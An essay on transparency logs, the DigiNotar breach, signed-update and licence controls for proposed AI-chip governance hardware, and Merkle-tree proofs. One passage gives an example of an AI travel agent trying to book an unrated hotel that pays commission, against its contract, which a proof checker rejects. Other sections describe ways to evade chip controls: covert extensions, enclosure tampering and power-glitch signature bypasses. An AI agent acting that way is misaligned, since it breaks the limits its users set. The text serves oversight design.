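# Transparency logs as accountability for signing authorities

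## Why misuse of a signing key can stay hidden

A transparency log is a public record that its operator can add to but cannot edit or shorten without leaving proof of the change. Its entries are items that an organisation has digitally signed, such as the certificates that identify websites, new versions of software, or the keys people use to encrypt messages. Engineers built such logs because signing organisations can easily abuse their power in private. Phones, browsers and servers act on a valid signature at once, even if nobody else knows it exists. The same problem would arise with proposed AI chips that run a workload only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it satisfies an approved rule. Someone has to sign the approvals, and anyone who can produce that signature, whether legitimately or through theft, controls what the chips will run.

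### Hashes, signatures and signing authorities

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always returns 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives an unrelated one. There are more possible files than hashes, so some files must share a hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do. A blind search would take about 2^128 attempts. A hash can therefore serve as the file's fingerprint. Transparency logs combine hashes in a structure called a Merkle tree to prove that nobody has altered an entry.

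To make digital signatures, a signer keeps a private key *sk* secret and publishes the matching public key pk(*sk*). A signing function takes *sk* and a message *m* and returns a signature. A verification function takes the signature, the message and the public key and returns true or false. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, gives the rule connecting the two functions as verify(sign(*m*, *sk*), *m*, pk(*sk*)) = true. Without *sk*, nobody can feasibly make a signature that passes verification. In practice, software usually signs a hash of the message, so a signature on a large program is as short as one on a sentence.

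The verification function takes only the message, the signature and the public key as inputs. Its result therefore can't depend on who signed or whether that person had permission or a court order. If a company officer signs a message on Monday and a thief signs the same message with the same key on Tuesday, both signatures pass verification.

A signing authority is a body whose signature makes devices accept a certificate, program, key or rule. On the web, certificate authorities do this by signing statements that a given public key belongs to, say, google.com. A browser comes with a list of root authorities, which vouch for further ones. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, count dozens of root authorities and hundreds of further ones, and an attacker who controls any of them can issue a false certificate for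 any site. In Treitz's simplified model, the browser checks that a root on its list has signed for the issuing authority, that both signatures in the chain verify, and that the certificate has not expired, all without consulting the website's owner.

### DigiNotar, 2011

Browsers around the world accepted certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and the Dutch state relied on them for citizens' logins, vehicle registration and property registration. The security firm Fox-IT investigated DigiNotar's collapse, first for the company and then for the interior ministry. *Black Tulip*, the firm's final report (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), found that an intruder entered DigiNotar's outer web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the part of the network that held the certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July.

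DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request, in a room behind a hand scanner, a PIN pad and interlocking doors. Authorised staff activated the keys with a smartcard and a PIN, and a second person had to approve each customer's request before signing. But the interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), describes a network with unpatched public web servers and a single Windows domain that covered every certificate server, with a password weak enough to guess by brute force. The intruder did not need to steal a key, because the certificate software automatically signed the requests that reached it while a key was active, and the second person's approval happened before requests reached the software.

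Hoogstraaten and colleagues list 531 false certificates under 53 names, including Google, Skype, Facebook, the Tor anonymity network, Microsoft's update service and the CIA, and they do not claim that the list is complete. The certificate that did the known damage was valid for every address under google.com. The attacker diverted people trying to reach Google to an imitation site, most likely by planting false answers in the servers that translate web addresses into network locations. The browser accepted the imitation site's certificate. The attacker could then probably read mail, collect passwords and login cookies, and use the mailbox to reset the victim's passwords on other services.

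Most browsers also sent the certificate's serial number to DigiNotar's server to check whether the company had withdrawn it. Only the logs of these checks make it possible to estimate the number of victims. The server's standard reply to a number it had no record of was "good", and it gave that reply 654,313 times for the false Google certificate, to 298,140 distinct internet addresses. Iran accounted for 95% of the requests. The investigators call the address count a very rough guide to the number of people, since several users can share an address and some old browsers never made the check. Several traces independently pointed to a perpetrator in Iran, and one script contained a phrase that investigators had also found after a breach at another authority, Comodo, that March.

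DigiNotar noticed the false certificates before anyone else did. On 19 July, an automated check that had stopped working ran again and found a mismatch between the certificates issued and the office's records. According to Prins, staff revoked 128 certificates that day, 129 on 21 July and 75 on 27 July, or 332 of the eventual 531. The company called in outside security consultants but did not tell the browser makers. Its parent, VASCO, later stated that an external audit had at the time found every false certificate revoked. A reader quoted that statement in a comment on *Fraudulent *.google.com Certificate* (Nightingale, 2011), which announced the problem to Firefox users. The audit was wrong, because the Google certificate had not been revoked. Its serial number was missing from the records of the system that had issued it, so staff working from those records had no entry to revoke.

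The misuse came to light on 28 August, 40 days after DigiNotar's own discovery, when a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning from Google Chrome on a Google help forum. Chrome had an extra rule, known as pinning, for Google's own sites. According to a description quoted in a comment under Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011), only a very small subset of authorities could vouch for Gmail, and DigiNotar was not one of them. Other readers complained there that American export law kept Iranians from downloading Chrome. If so, the people under attack were among the least likely to have the one browser that displayed the warning. Pinning can also protect only a limited number of sites because, as Syta and colleagues point out, browser makers cannot hard-code keys for the whole web. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on the evening of 29 August.

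Accounts of how long the attack lasted differ. Tehran Bureau's *Internet Security Attacks on Iran Google Users Went Undetected for 2 Months* (2011) and *Operation Black Tulip*, from the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, both give a duration of almost two months. The final report supports a shorter period of actual harm. The certificate was revoked 50 days after its creation, but mass use began only on 4 August, which leaves about 25 days of large-scale interception. The number of affected addresses was still growing when the interception ended.

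DigiNotar generally kept its log files on the servers the intruder had taken over, and someone had tampered with the logs. Suspicious entries were therefore weak evidence, and a lack of them was not evidence that nothing had happened. The company also had not logged serial numbers at the time of issue, so investigators identified false certificates largely by their conspicuous names and could have missed any with ordinary names. This uncertainty contributed to the company's collapse. *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011), by Firefox maker Mozilla, gave the unknown scope of the breach as one reason for permanently removing the authority, along with DigiNotar's failure to report false certificates that covered one of Mozilla's own sites. A Dutch court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

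### Covert, coerced and mistaken approvals

Here, an approval is any signed statement by an authority that devices act on. An approval is covert when its signers, or a thief using the key, mean to hide it from the public. DigiNotar's false certificates were covert because the intruder meant to hide them, and the company then kept quiet about them too. An approval is coerced when the rightful signers make it under legal or other compulsion. An approval is mistaken when they make it in good faith but it turns out to be wrong, for example because a clerk confuses two customers or a committee passes a rule with a loophole that no member saw.

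Coercion of a signing authority is often secret, but it need not be. Syta and colleagues describe a case that is both coerced and secret: a government that wants access to personal devices coerces or bribes a software vendor to sign a doctored update and send it to particular users, while everyone else receives the clean one. A government could also compel an approval openly, by a published order, and a public log would then add little to what newspapers had already reported. Signers who approve something by mistake have no motive to hide it and should welcome a stranger who finds the fault, so publishing the approval helps because more people can look for the fault.

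These categories describe what the signers knew and wanted, which the signed data does not record. A dishonest insider can openly approve a harmful rule and later call it an oversight, and the signature would be the same if it had been one.

### Making misuse visible, and what accountability means

DigiNotar's doors, smartcards and four-eyes rule were meant to prevent bad signatures. Treitz notes that Certificate Transparency, the public logging system for web certificates, does not prevent malicious behaviour and only aims to make it visible early. Once a false certificate is visible, the authority can revoke it, users can change their passwords, and browser makers can drop an authority that has shown itself unfit. Syta and colleagues argue that the likelihood of detection can also deter misuse, because it makes a stolen key less useful to an attacker who depends on secrecy. That argument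 is weaker against an attacker who needs only an hour or does not mind being caught. Syta and colleagues also concede that detection after the fact leaves victims in a race with the attacker.

Accountability also depends on visibility. Under the definition Treitz uses, a system provides accountability for a property, such as nobody accepting a false certificate for Google, if, whenever that property fails, the system identifies every party whose departure from the rules caused the failure and blames no innocent party. If an attack needed several parties acting together, the system must name them jointly. If the evidence implicates nobody, the property held. The definition does not cover punishment. Treitz finds that Certificate Transparency by itself meets this standard only on the assumption that the logs are honest.

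Once the Gmail user had posted the certificate, anyone could verify that DigiNotar's key had signed it, and the company could not plausibly deny it. But the signature did not show who had used the key. A year of forensic work on that question ended with a set of Iranian internet addresses. The formal definition allows for this by treating any party under an attacker's control as a proper target of blame. "Responsible" in this sense covers an authority that was broken into or pressured by a government, as well as one that sold its signature. Identifying the authority is enough to tell people whose approvals to stop accepting, but not who was morally at fault.

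### The conditions on which public logging depends

If every browser in 2011 had refused certificates that were absent from a public log, the intruder would have had to publish a certificate for Google, signed by a small Dutch company, before using it. This would have protected people only if the six conditions below all held. If, for illustration, each had a 90% chance of holding given that the ones above it held, all six would hold about 53% of the time.

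1. Every approval that devices accept is in the log. If devices will act on a signature alone, a thief simply skips the log, much as the false Google certificate never appeared in the issuing system's own records.
2. Everyone sees the same log. Syta and colleagues note that an attacker who steals the keys of one certificate authority and two logs, or coerces signatures from them, could show a victim a false log that the public never sees.
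3. Outsiders can read the entries. A bare hash proves that an authority signed something without disclosing what, and some approvals contain matter that their signers have good reason to keep confidential.
4. Someone does read them. Treitz puts the volume of new web certificates at tens of millions a day, far more than anyone will come across by chance.
5. The reader recognises the harm. Treitz observes that whether a certificate is false depends on what the site's owner knows. Google could say at once that it had not ordered a certificate from DigiNotar, and a stranger could not. Monitors did find false certificates from the authority Symantec in public logs, so recognition is possible, at least where an owner exists who knows the right answer.
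6. There is time to act, and somebody with the power to do so. Mozilla released a new Firefox without DigiNotar's root a day after learning of the false certificate, and Nightingale expected automatic updates to take a further 24 to 48 hours to reach users. People who did not update stayed exposed wherever their browser failed to check for revocation, and nobody could recall the mail that the attacker had already read.

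## What proof-checking AI hardware would accept, and on whose signature

Logging every approval requires knowing what kinds of approval there are. For AI chips that run only proven workloads, that list has to come from proposals. Some are from researchers who want programs to carry mathematical proofs, and others are from researchers who want security hardware to enforce rules on AI chips. Proof-checking AI hardware would combine the two approaches.

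### Programs that carry their own proofs

Proof-carrying code goes back to George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program arrives with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a stated property, and the computer checks the proof before it runs the program. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, want to require this for anything run on powerful AI hardware. Their scheme relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. Finding a proof can mean searching a space that grows exponentially with the proof's length. For checking, they cite a program for the proof language Metamath that is only 300 lines long and takes time proportional to the length of the proof.

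The device computes check(*p*, *π*, *S*), where *p* is the program, *π* the proof and *S* the specification, a formal statement of the required property. If the checker has no faults, a result of true means that *p* satisfies *S*, whoever wrote *p* and *π*, so even a hostile company or an untrustworthy AI system can supply both. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to write most of the programs and proofs, but they want people to write the specifications with AI's help, and they would not let AI write the checker.

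The specification and the checker need signatures, but a proof doesn't, because an invalid proof fails the check. Every program satisfies a specification with no requirements, and a faulty checker may accept any proof. A proof can't show which specification or checker the relevant parties agreed on, so the chip needs other evidence of their agreement, usually a digital signature.

Tegmark and Omohundro use the term "provable contract" for secure hardware that checks an action against a formal specification before allowing it. The action could be running a program on an AI chip, flying a drone or synthesising DNA. A "provable meta-contract" governs how people create or change these contracts, for example through a precisely defined voting procedure. Whoever can win that vote can change what the hardware will run, but they don't specify who would vote in this example. They also concede that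 parts of their scheme don't exist yet.

### The flexHEG design

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the most detailed proposal for such hardware and for changing its rules. The British research funder ARIA commissioned three linked reports on them. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes an AI chip that shares a sealed enclosure with a small auxiliary computer, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions would pass through this processor, which could sign statements about what the chip has done or block workloads that break a set of rules. The design would be open source so that rival states could inspect it.

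The second report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), works out one rule in detail, a cap on the number of arithmetic operations that go into one AI model. Each guarantee processor keeps a table of operation counts, one for every chip whose work could have influenced its data, and attaches the table to whatever it sends to another chip. The receiving processor adds any chip it has no entry for and, for the others, keeps the higher of the two counts. Keeping a separate count for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, the first would add the returning 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, when the true figure is 3,000. The processor halts the work when the counts in its table add up to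 the cap, which might be 10^26 operations and could be raised to 10^27 by changing one number in a file.

This rule relies on measurement, and the chip checks no formal proof. Petrie and Aarne also consider having developers declare every operation in advance so that the processor can analyse the whole plan. They note that Rice's theorem may be an obstacle, because it shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Proof-carrying code avoids this obstacle by leaving the developer to find the proof, but it rejects safe programs that nobody has managed to prove safe.

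David Dalrymple, who conceived flexHEGs, originally wanted a design closer to Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, in which the device would enforce an internationally agreed ruleset by itself and that ruleset would limit what future rulesets could contain. Petrie and colleagues, Dalrymple among them, concluded that this design was probably infeasible for early versions. A chip can't observe malicious intent, and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for an automatic check. Limits on future rules would also need a formal language for defining terms such as "backdoor", and a bottom layer of firmware (the code built into a device) that nobody could correct later. Early devices would therefore place little or no technical limit on what a sufficient group of signers could approve.

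The signature check also depends on the enclosure. A known attack disturbs a chip's power supply at the moment it verifies a signature, so that unsigned code passes. Sensors in the flexHEG enclosure would detect a break-in and erase the device's secret keys, and some versions would also destroy the chip, for instance by discharging capacitors into it. Petrie and Aarne think that state-backed attackers could probably still defeat the best enclosures available, though they find the cost per chip hard to estimate. A chip altered this way can run forbidden work without approval, and that work would not appear in a log of approvals.

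### The update check, step by step

A flexHEG device would accept new rules only if enough authorised parties had signed them. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for this check, called *k* of *n* because it needs *k* valid signatures from *n* authorised signers. The device already stores the signers' public keys and the number *k*. When an update arrives with signatures attached, the check runs as follows.

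1. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the update file.
2. Start an empty list of valid signers.
3. Take the first signature and look up its signer. If the signer is not authorised, skip the signature.
4. If that signer is already on the list, skip the signature, so that one party can't count twice.
5. Verify the signature against the hash with the signer's stored public key. If it passes, add the signer to the list.
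6. If the list now holds *k* signers, return true and stop. Otherwise repeat steps 3 to 5 with the next signature, and return false if none remain.

If an update needs three of five signatures, the check stops at the third. The result is the same whether the other two parties refused, were slow to reply or never heard of the update.

A bloc of states can stop an update only if it controls at least *n* − *k* + 1 of the keys, which is three in this example. The third flexHEG report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), puts the figure at *n* − *k*, but that is one too few, since the remaining *k* keys would still be enough to pass the update. Aarne and Petrie worry that states without a blocking share could face rules aimed at them, such as one that slows down a type of chip only they use. Their basic configuration therefore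 requires every approver to sign. The approvers would be a few major states or groups of states, whose public keys the manufacturer would install when assembling the device. Unanimity makes rule changes slow, and rules can be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. But every approver will know about a new rule unless someone has stolen or misused its key.

Petrie and Aarne also allow different thresholds for different changes. Replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, while changing a number within a permitted range might need fewer signatures. An update could also change the list of signers or the value of *k*, so one covertly approved update could replace all the keys on the list with an attacker's, who could then sign later updates alone.

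### Expiry, extensions and licences

A signed update has no effect on a device whose owner never installs it. Aarne and Petrie therefore give every update an expiry date, which a clock on the device enforces. An update might last three months, for example, or perhaps one month for the earliest versions so that engineers can fix faults quickly. When it expires, the device locks until the owner installs a current one. Without forced expiry, a state could keep an old update while its rivals installed a stricter rule, and then be the only one still able to break that rule.

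If the approvers can't agree on an update before the current rules expire, every device locks. An approver that had found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign in order to disable everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller group, perhaps a majority or even a single approver, sign an extension of the current rules.

Petrie and Aarne describe another way to force updates, in which the chip needs a new licence at regular intervals. Each licence states a minimum firmware version, and the guarantee processor stops the chip if the installed version is older or if too much time has passed since the last licence. Licences can reach the device by any channel, including a one-way link to a data centre with no internet connection. A three-month licence lets an operator ignore a new rule for up to three months, and the same delay would apply to a fix for a harmful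 update. If the device measures usage instead of time, the operator could save the allowance by leaving the chip idle.

An expiring licence also works as an off switch, since the authority can decline to renew it. Petrie and colleagues call this the only reliable off switch, because the owner controls what reaches the device and could block an order to stop.

To limit the power of whoever signs updates and licences, a device might fall back on a baseline ruleset when its permissions expire. Nobody could revoke this ruleset, which would always allow some computing, such as work on small clusters of chips or workloads that authorities had signed as safe. Petrie and Aarne point out that if someone found a security hole in the fallback version, nobody could repair it without the users' cooperation. A generous fallback would also weaken the rules, while a very strict one would barely protect users.

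### What the device accepts on a signature

The table combines the flexHEG update process with the specification and checker that proof-carrying code would add. FlexHEG firmware would contain the rules and the code that checks them in one file. A proof-checking device could accept them separately, so a log reader could see which had changed.

| Signed object | What it controls | Likely signers |
|---|---|---|
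| Specification | Which property a workload's proof must establish | All approvers, or *k* of *n* |
| Checker version | Which proofs count as valid | All approvers, or *k* of *n* |
| Parameter file | Numbers within a rule, such as a cap on operations | Possibly a smaller majority |
| Approver keys | Whose signatures count from then on | The current approvers, after the manufacturer installs the first set |
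| Threshold rule | How many signatures each kind of change needs | The current approvers |
| Lifetime extension | How long existing rules stay valid | A majority, or a single approver |
| Licence | Whether a device may keep running, and the oldest version it may run | A manufacturer, a regulator, or one or more governments |
| Permanent workload approval | What may run even under the fallback rules | Undecided |
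| Cluster approval | Which other chips a device may send data to | An outside governance body, in one variant |

These objects would differ greatly in number. Specifications might change a few times a year. If a million chips each needed an individual licence every three months, the authorities would sign four million licences a year. The workload approval is the most permanent object. Petrie and colleagues warn that the full danger of an AI model may become clear only long after its release, and by then nobody could withdraw the approval.

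### The secret extension

Lifetime extensions need fewer signatures than new rules, so they are easier to approve covertly. Aarne and Petrie describe a case in which all the approvers sign a stricter ruleset after learning of a new risk. One of them could then secretly sign an extension of the old rules and keep using them in some of its own data centres. The extension is genuine and passes the check. The devices that receive it cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists, because their operator controls what reaches them.

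One remedy is to require more signatures for an extension. If *e* of the *n* approvers must sign, a secret extension needs *e* conspirators, while *n* − *e* + 1 approvers can block any extension and threaten a lockdown to extract concessions. Each additional required signature means that cheating takes one more approver and blackmail takes one fewer. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two can cheat together or blackmail the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome that leverage if it forced a reluctant approver to accept stricter safety rules.

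Another remedy is remote attestation, in which each chip would send a signed statement of the firmware version it was running. Rollback protection would stop the chip from returning to an older version after an update. A state could still claim that some chips had been lost in transit when it had moved them to a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest elsewhere that governments could restore confidence by verifiably denying licences to missing chips. To do this, governments would have to prove that they had not signed licences for those chips.

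The third remedy would keep an approver's private key inside a dedicated guarantee processor, which would put a serial number or timestamp on everything it signed and keep track of earlier signatures. It could then prevent the approver from signing updates or extensions with conflicting lifetimes or serial numbers. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. The protection fails if a copy of the key exists outside the device. The device must also handle honest overlaps, as when approvers extend the old rules in January because talks have stalled and then agree on new ones in February. Refusing the February signature would delay the new rules until the extension expires, while allowing it would leave the old rules valid on any chip that has the extension.

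### Proving that nobody signed

An approver can prove that it signed an update by showing the signature. Petrie and Aarne say that proving it did not sign one would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the private key. A signature is a short string of data that anyone can copy and hide, and making one need not leave a trace outside the signing device. The evidence, which DigiNotar's investigators did not have, would need to cover the main key and its backups and show that no other copy exists.

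The problem matters most for chips that inspectors can't reach. Petrie and colleagues explain that if a government could prove it had issued no licence for a missing chip, other states would know that the chip could not be operating. A public log could help without such a proof. If chips accepted a licence only with an inclusion proof, a short list of hashes showing that the log contains the licence, then a secret signature would be useless by itself. Other states would need to check only the log, provided the missing chip still enforced this requirement.

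### How much of this exists

Several of the components are already in use. Devices with secure boot run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and some also have rollback protection. IBM and Private Machines sell tamper-responding security modules with the highest rating under the US FIPS 140 standard. The complete flexHEG design was still a research plan when the three reports appeared in 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype of a small part of the system, which uses high-resolution measurements of a chip's power consumption. They estimate that an independent project with $10 million to $100 million could produce a working version, and that deployment might take two to four years if it were easy to add to existing hardware. If chip makers had to build it into new designs, they expect the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier of AI development.

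Baker, Kulp and colleagues at RAND (2025) reached a similar view of the wider field in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reporting that many of the technologies they survey "have yet to be built or stress-tested". They class flexHEGs among devices that intercept the data passing between AI chips, and report that the strongest versions of these devices need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

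*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) takes proof checking further in software with the Airlock, a program that controls what an AI agent can do with outside tools. Two parties sign a formal contract, and the agent must attach a proof to every action it requests. The Airlock uses the contract and its models of the tools to write the statement to be proved, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent must keep a family's bookings within 2,000 euros and use only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. When the agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency commission, the Airlock rejects the request because the statement to be proved is false. Ciliberto and colleagues have published code and machine-checked proofs of their main results in the proof language Lean. The proofs cover the software design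 under stated assumptions, including an honest execution environment, and don't extend to AI chips.

Neither the flexHEG update check nor the licence check looks for an approval in a public log. Petrie and Aarne do suggest public records for two other parts of the design. For a rule that delays the use of outside data, a hash in a public blockchain could show that the data had existed for long enough. Each party monitoring manufacture could also publish its own table of the devices' public keys, so that outsiders could compare the tables. They suggest no such record for updates, extensions or licences. Their simplest way to distribute an update is to publish it for operators to download, but the device would accept the same file if it arrived privately.

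## How an append-only log proves what it contains

A public log helps against covert approvals only if outsiders can easily confirm that a given approval is in the log and that the operator has not removed or changed older ones. Anyone could check both by downloading the whole log every time, but logs of web certificates run to terabytes. A Merkle tree cuts the download to less than a kilobyte by making inclusion and consistency proofs possible, which are short lists of hashes. These are different from the formal proofs that workloads would carry on proof-checking hardware.

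### The tree

Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, define the tree over an ordered list of entries. Write H for SHA-256 and ‖ for joining two strings end to end. Three rules give the hash of any list:

- The hash of an empty list is H of the empty string.
- The hash of a list with one entry *d* is H(0x00 ‖ *d*), where 0x00 is a single byte with the value zero. This is a leaf hash.
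- For a list of *n* entries, with *n* above 1, let *k* be the largest power of two smaller than *n*. Hash the first *k* entries as one list and the remaining *n* − *k* as another, by these same rules. The hash of the whole list is H(0x01 ‖ first hash ‖ second hash). This is a node hash.

The hash of the complete list is the root hash. The number of entries fixes the shape of the tree, so two people with the same list always compute the same root. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) keeps these rules but lets each log choose its hash function from an approved set.

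The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 stop anyone from passing off a node as an entry. Without them, the root of a two-entry log would be H(h0 ‖ h1), the hash of a 64-byte string. A dishonest operator could claim that the log held one entry, consisting of those 64 bytes, and the root would match. With the prefixes, leaf and node hash inputs always begin with different bytes, so a match would require two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, and nobody knows how to find such a pair.

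### Proving that an entry is in the log

Take a log of eight entries, d0 to d7. Let h0 be the leaf hash of d0, h01 the node hash over h0 and h1, and so on up to the root, R8.

```
                      R8
              /                \
          h0123                h4567
         /     \              /     \
      h01       h23        h45       h67
      / \       / \        / \       / \
    h0   h1   h2   h3    h4   h5   h6   h7
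```

A reader who holds R8 and has a copy of d5 wants to know whether d5 is in the log. The operator sends three hashes, h4, h67 and h0123. The reader then computes:

1. h5 = H(0x00 ‖ d5)
2. h45 = H(0x01 ‖ h4 ‖ h5)
3. h4567 = H(0x01 ‖ h45 ‖ h67)
4. H(0x01 ‖ h0123 ‖ h4567), which must equal R8.

The entry's position determines which hash goes on the left at each step. Position 5 is 101 in binary. Reading from the right, a 1 puts the supplied hash on the left and a 0 puts it on the right, with a small adjustment when the tree is not full. The operator can't make a different entry pass the check at position 5, because some step would then have to produce the same hash from different inputs. The reader doesn't need to see the other seven entries.

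Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of n entries needs a proof of about log2(n) hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, a million entries need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and a billion need 30, or 960 bytes. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a log of AI agents' actions and reports proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, at 10,000 entries. A log that added four million AI chip licences a year would hold 40 million after ten years, and a chip could check its own licence against the root with 26 hashes, or 832 bytes.

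### Proving that nothing older has changed

Suppose the reader last looked when the log had six entries. For six entries *k* is 4, so the root at that time was R6 = H(0x01 ‖ h0123 ‖ h45), with h45 directly below the root. The operator has since added d6 and d7 and now publishes R8. To show that the new log only extends the old one, the operator sends h45, h67 and h0123, and the reader computes:

1. H(0x01 ‖ h0123 ‖ h45), which must equal the saved R6.
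2. h4567 = H(0x01 ‖ h45 ‖ h67)
3. H(0x01 ‖ h0123 ‖ h4567), which must equal R8.

The same h0123 and h45 go into both roots, so the first six entries are the same and in the same order. If the operator had quietly replaced d2, then h2, h23 and h0123 would also have changed. Sending the new h0123 would make step 1 fail, and sending the old one would make step 3 fail. Accidental changes have the same effect, and a single flipped bit put a certificate log called Yeti 2022 out of service.

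A consistency proof for a log of *n* entries needs at most ⌈log2 *n*⌉ + 1 hashes. For a million entries, that is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. Proving that a log grew from four entries to eight takes only one hash, h4567, because the old root, h0123, is a node in the new tree.

### Checkpoints

These calculations compare entries with a root hash, so the reader needs to know that the root came from the log. Log operators therefore publish checkpoints, also called signed tree heads, which are signed statements of the log's size and root hash at one moment. One common text format gives the log's name, the number of entries and the root hash on separate lines, followed by a signature. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft for a new kind of web certificate with the inclusion proof built in, defines a checkpoint as a description of the complete state of the log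 at some time. The root depends on every entry, so an operator who signs a checkpoint commits to the whole list.

Monitors read every entry, so they can recompute the root themselves instead of checking proofs. They hash the entries in order and merge two neighbouring hashes whenever both cover the same number of entries. After computing h3, for example, they merge h2 with h3 and then h01 with h23. An ordinary laptop can do the roughly two million hash computations for a million entries in seconds, keeping only about 20 hashes in memory.

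A consistency proof compares only two checkpoints that the same reader holds. Suppose a regulator in Ottawa saved R6 and later verified R8 against it. She knows that nobody has rewritten the six entries she was shown earlier. A regulator in Seoul could hold a different signed checkpoint for eight entries, with a different d5 beneath it, and every proof he received would verify against his own root. Neither could discover this alone, but if they compared checkpoints, the operator's signatures on different roots for the same size would prove that it had cheated.

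In the first version of the Certificate Transparency protocol, published in 2013, Laurie and colleagues called the logs "untrusted" and expected comparisons of roots to expose a log that showed different things to different people. In version 2.0, Laurie and colleagues concede that such a log can get around the audits they describe, and that users must treat each log as a trusted third party until there is a way to compare views. Engineers have since developed witnesses, independent parties who sign checkpoints, for this purpose.

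### Hash chains, blockchains and private logs

An ordinary hash chain also exposes edits. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so changing an old record changes every later hash. Adding a record takes little computation, but proofs are long. To show that the first record belongs to a chain of a million, the operator has to supply a hash for every later record, about 32 megabytes. Zhang gives the length of these proofs as the reason for choosing a Merkle tree. A chain would be adequate for a handful of new specifications a year, since a reader could download all of them, but not for four million licences a year.

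Blockchains also link records by hashes, and many put a Merkle tree inside each block. They add consensus, a protocol by which computers with different owners agree on what comes next. A transparency log has one operator who decides the order, so the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda describes such logs as a way to apply cryptographic accountability to centralised systems. Readers of a log can catch an operator who keeps two versions of history if they compare what they were shown. Consensus is meant to stop a second version from being accepted at all, as long as enough participants are honest. Classical protocols need more than two thirds of participants to be honest, so tolerating one dishonest computer takes four in total. The participants also have to exchange messages before any entry is final, and somebody has to decide who may take part. Rival states that would not accept any single operator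 might reasonably take on this overhead for a few specifications a year, but it is harder to justify for licences.

A private audit log can use the same tree structure and give much weaker assurance. Zhang's software, PunkGo, records what AI agents do on a person's own computer and is designed to stop the agents from altering the record. But Zhang acknowledges that someone with full administrative access to the machine could stop the software, edit the stored events and rebuild the tree. The new tree would be internally consistent, so only an earlier root, kept where the administrator couldn't reach it, would show that the history had changed. Zhang leaves storing roots elsewhere and running the software on protected hardware to future work.

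The intruder controlled the servers that held DigiNotar's log files, so keeping a Merkle tree on those servers would have helped little. If the company had sent a checkpoint to an outsider every hour, investigators could have identified the records that predated the break-in and were still intact, though they could not have recovered any that the intruder had deleted.

### Logs as static files

When a reader requests a proof from an older certificate log, the server looks up the entry in a database, works out which hashes the reader needs and sends them. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) explains why Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority that also runs logs, abandoned this design. Six months of certificates filled a database of 7 to 10 terabytes, and the annual bill for the logs was approaching seven figures. One test log failed when it hit a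 16-tebibyte limit in the database software. Readers who tried to download everything sometimes overloaded the servers, and limiting their requests slowed the search for false certificates. Let's Encrypt planned to stop adding to its old logs on 30 November 2025 and to shut them down on 28 February 2026.

The replacement design, proposed in 2023, publishes the tree as ordinary files called tiles. Parts of it come directly from the log that protects software packages for the Go programming language, according to Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025). A full tile holds 256 hashes, or 8,192 bytes. Tiles at the bottom level hold leaf hashes. Each hash one level up is the root of a full tile below, so it covers 256 entries, and each hash two levels up covers 65,536. Separate files hold the entries themselves, also 256 at a time.

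Readers work out which tiles they need and build the proof themselves. For entry 300,000 in a log of a million, they fetch the bottom tile that contains its leaf hash, the two tiles above it, and two partly filled tiles at the right-hand edge of the tree. These tiles total about 21 kilobytes, and the proof built from them is 640 bytes.

The extra download is worthwhile because every reader uses the same files. Aas points out that the old servers gave a different reply for every certificate, so a shared cache did not help. The log adds new entries only on the right-hand side of the tree, so a full tile never changes, just as h0123 was the same with six entries as with eight. The software package *tiles* (2026) follows the same principle and stores a hash only once it is permanent. Any web host can therefore keep copies, and readers need not trust the host, because a wrong hash would lead to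 a wrong root. transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs*, written by developers of log software at Google, notes that the hashing and proofs are unchanged and argues that logs that are easier and cheaper to run make the whole system stronger. According to Aas, the cost of the old design had limited how many organisations were willing to run a log.

### What the hashes leave open

The transparency.dev article *Transparency Logs* distinguishes four checks. The first three are that an entry is in the log, that the log has only grown, and that everyone sees the same entries. If all three pass, nobody needs to trust the operator. The fourth is to read the entries and look for wrongdoing. The article warns that people often forget one or more of the four, and that "Lies can also be recorded in logs". For example, if DigiNotar's false Google certificate had been in a Merkle tree, its inclusion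 proof would have verified.

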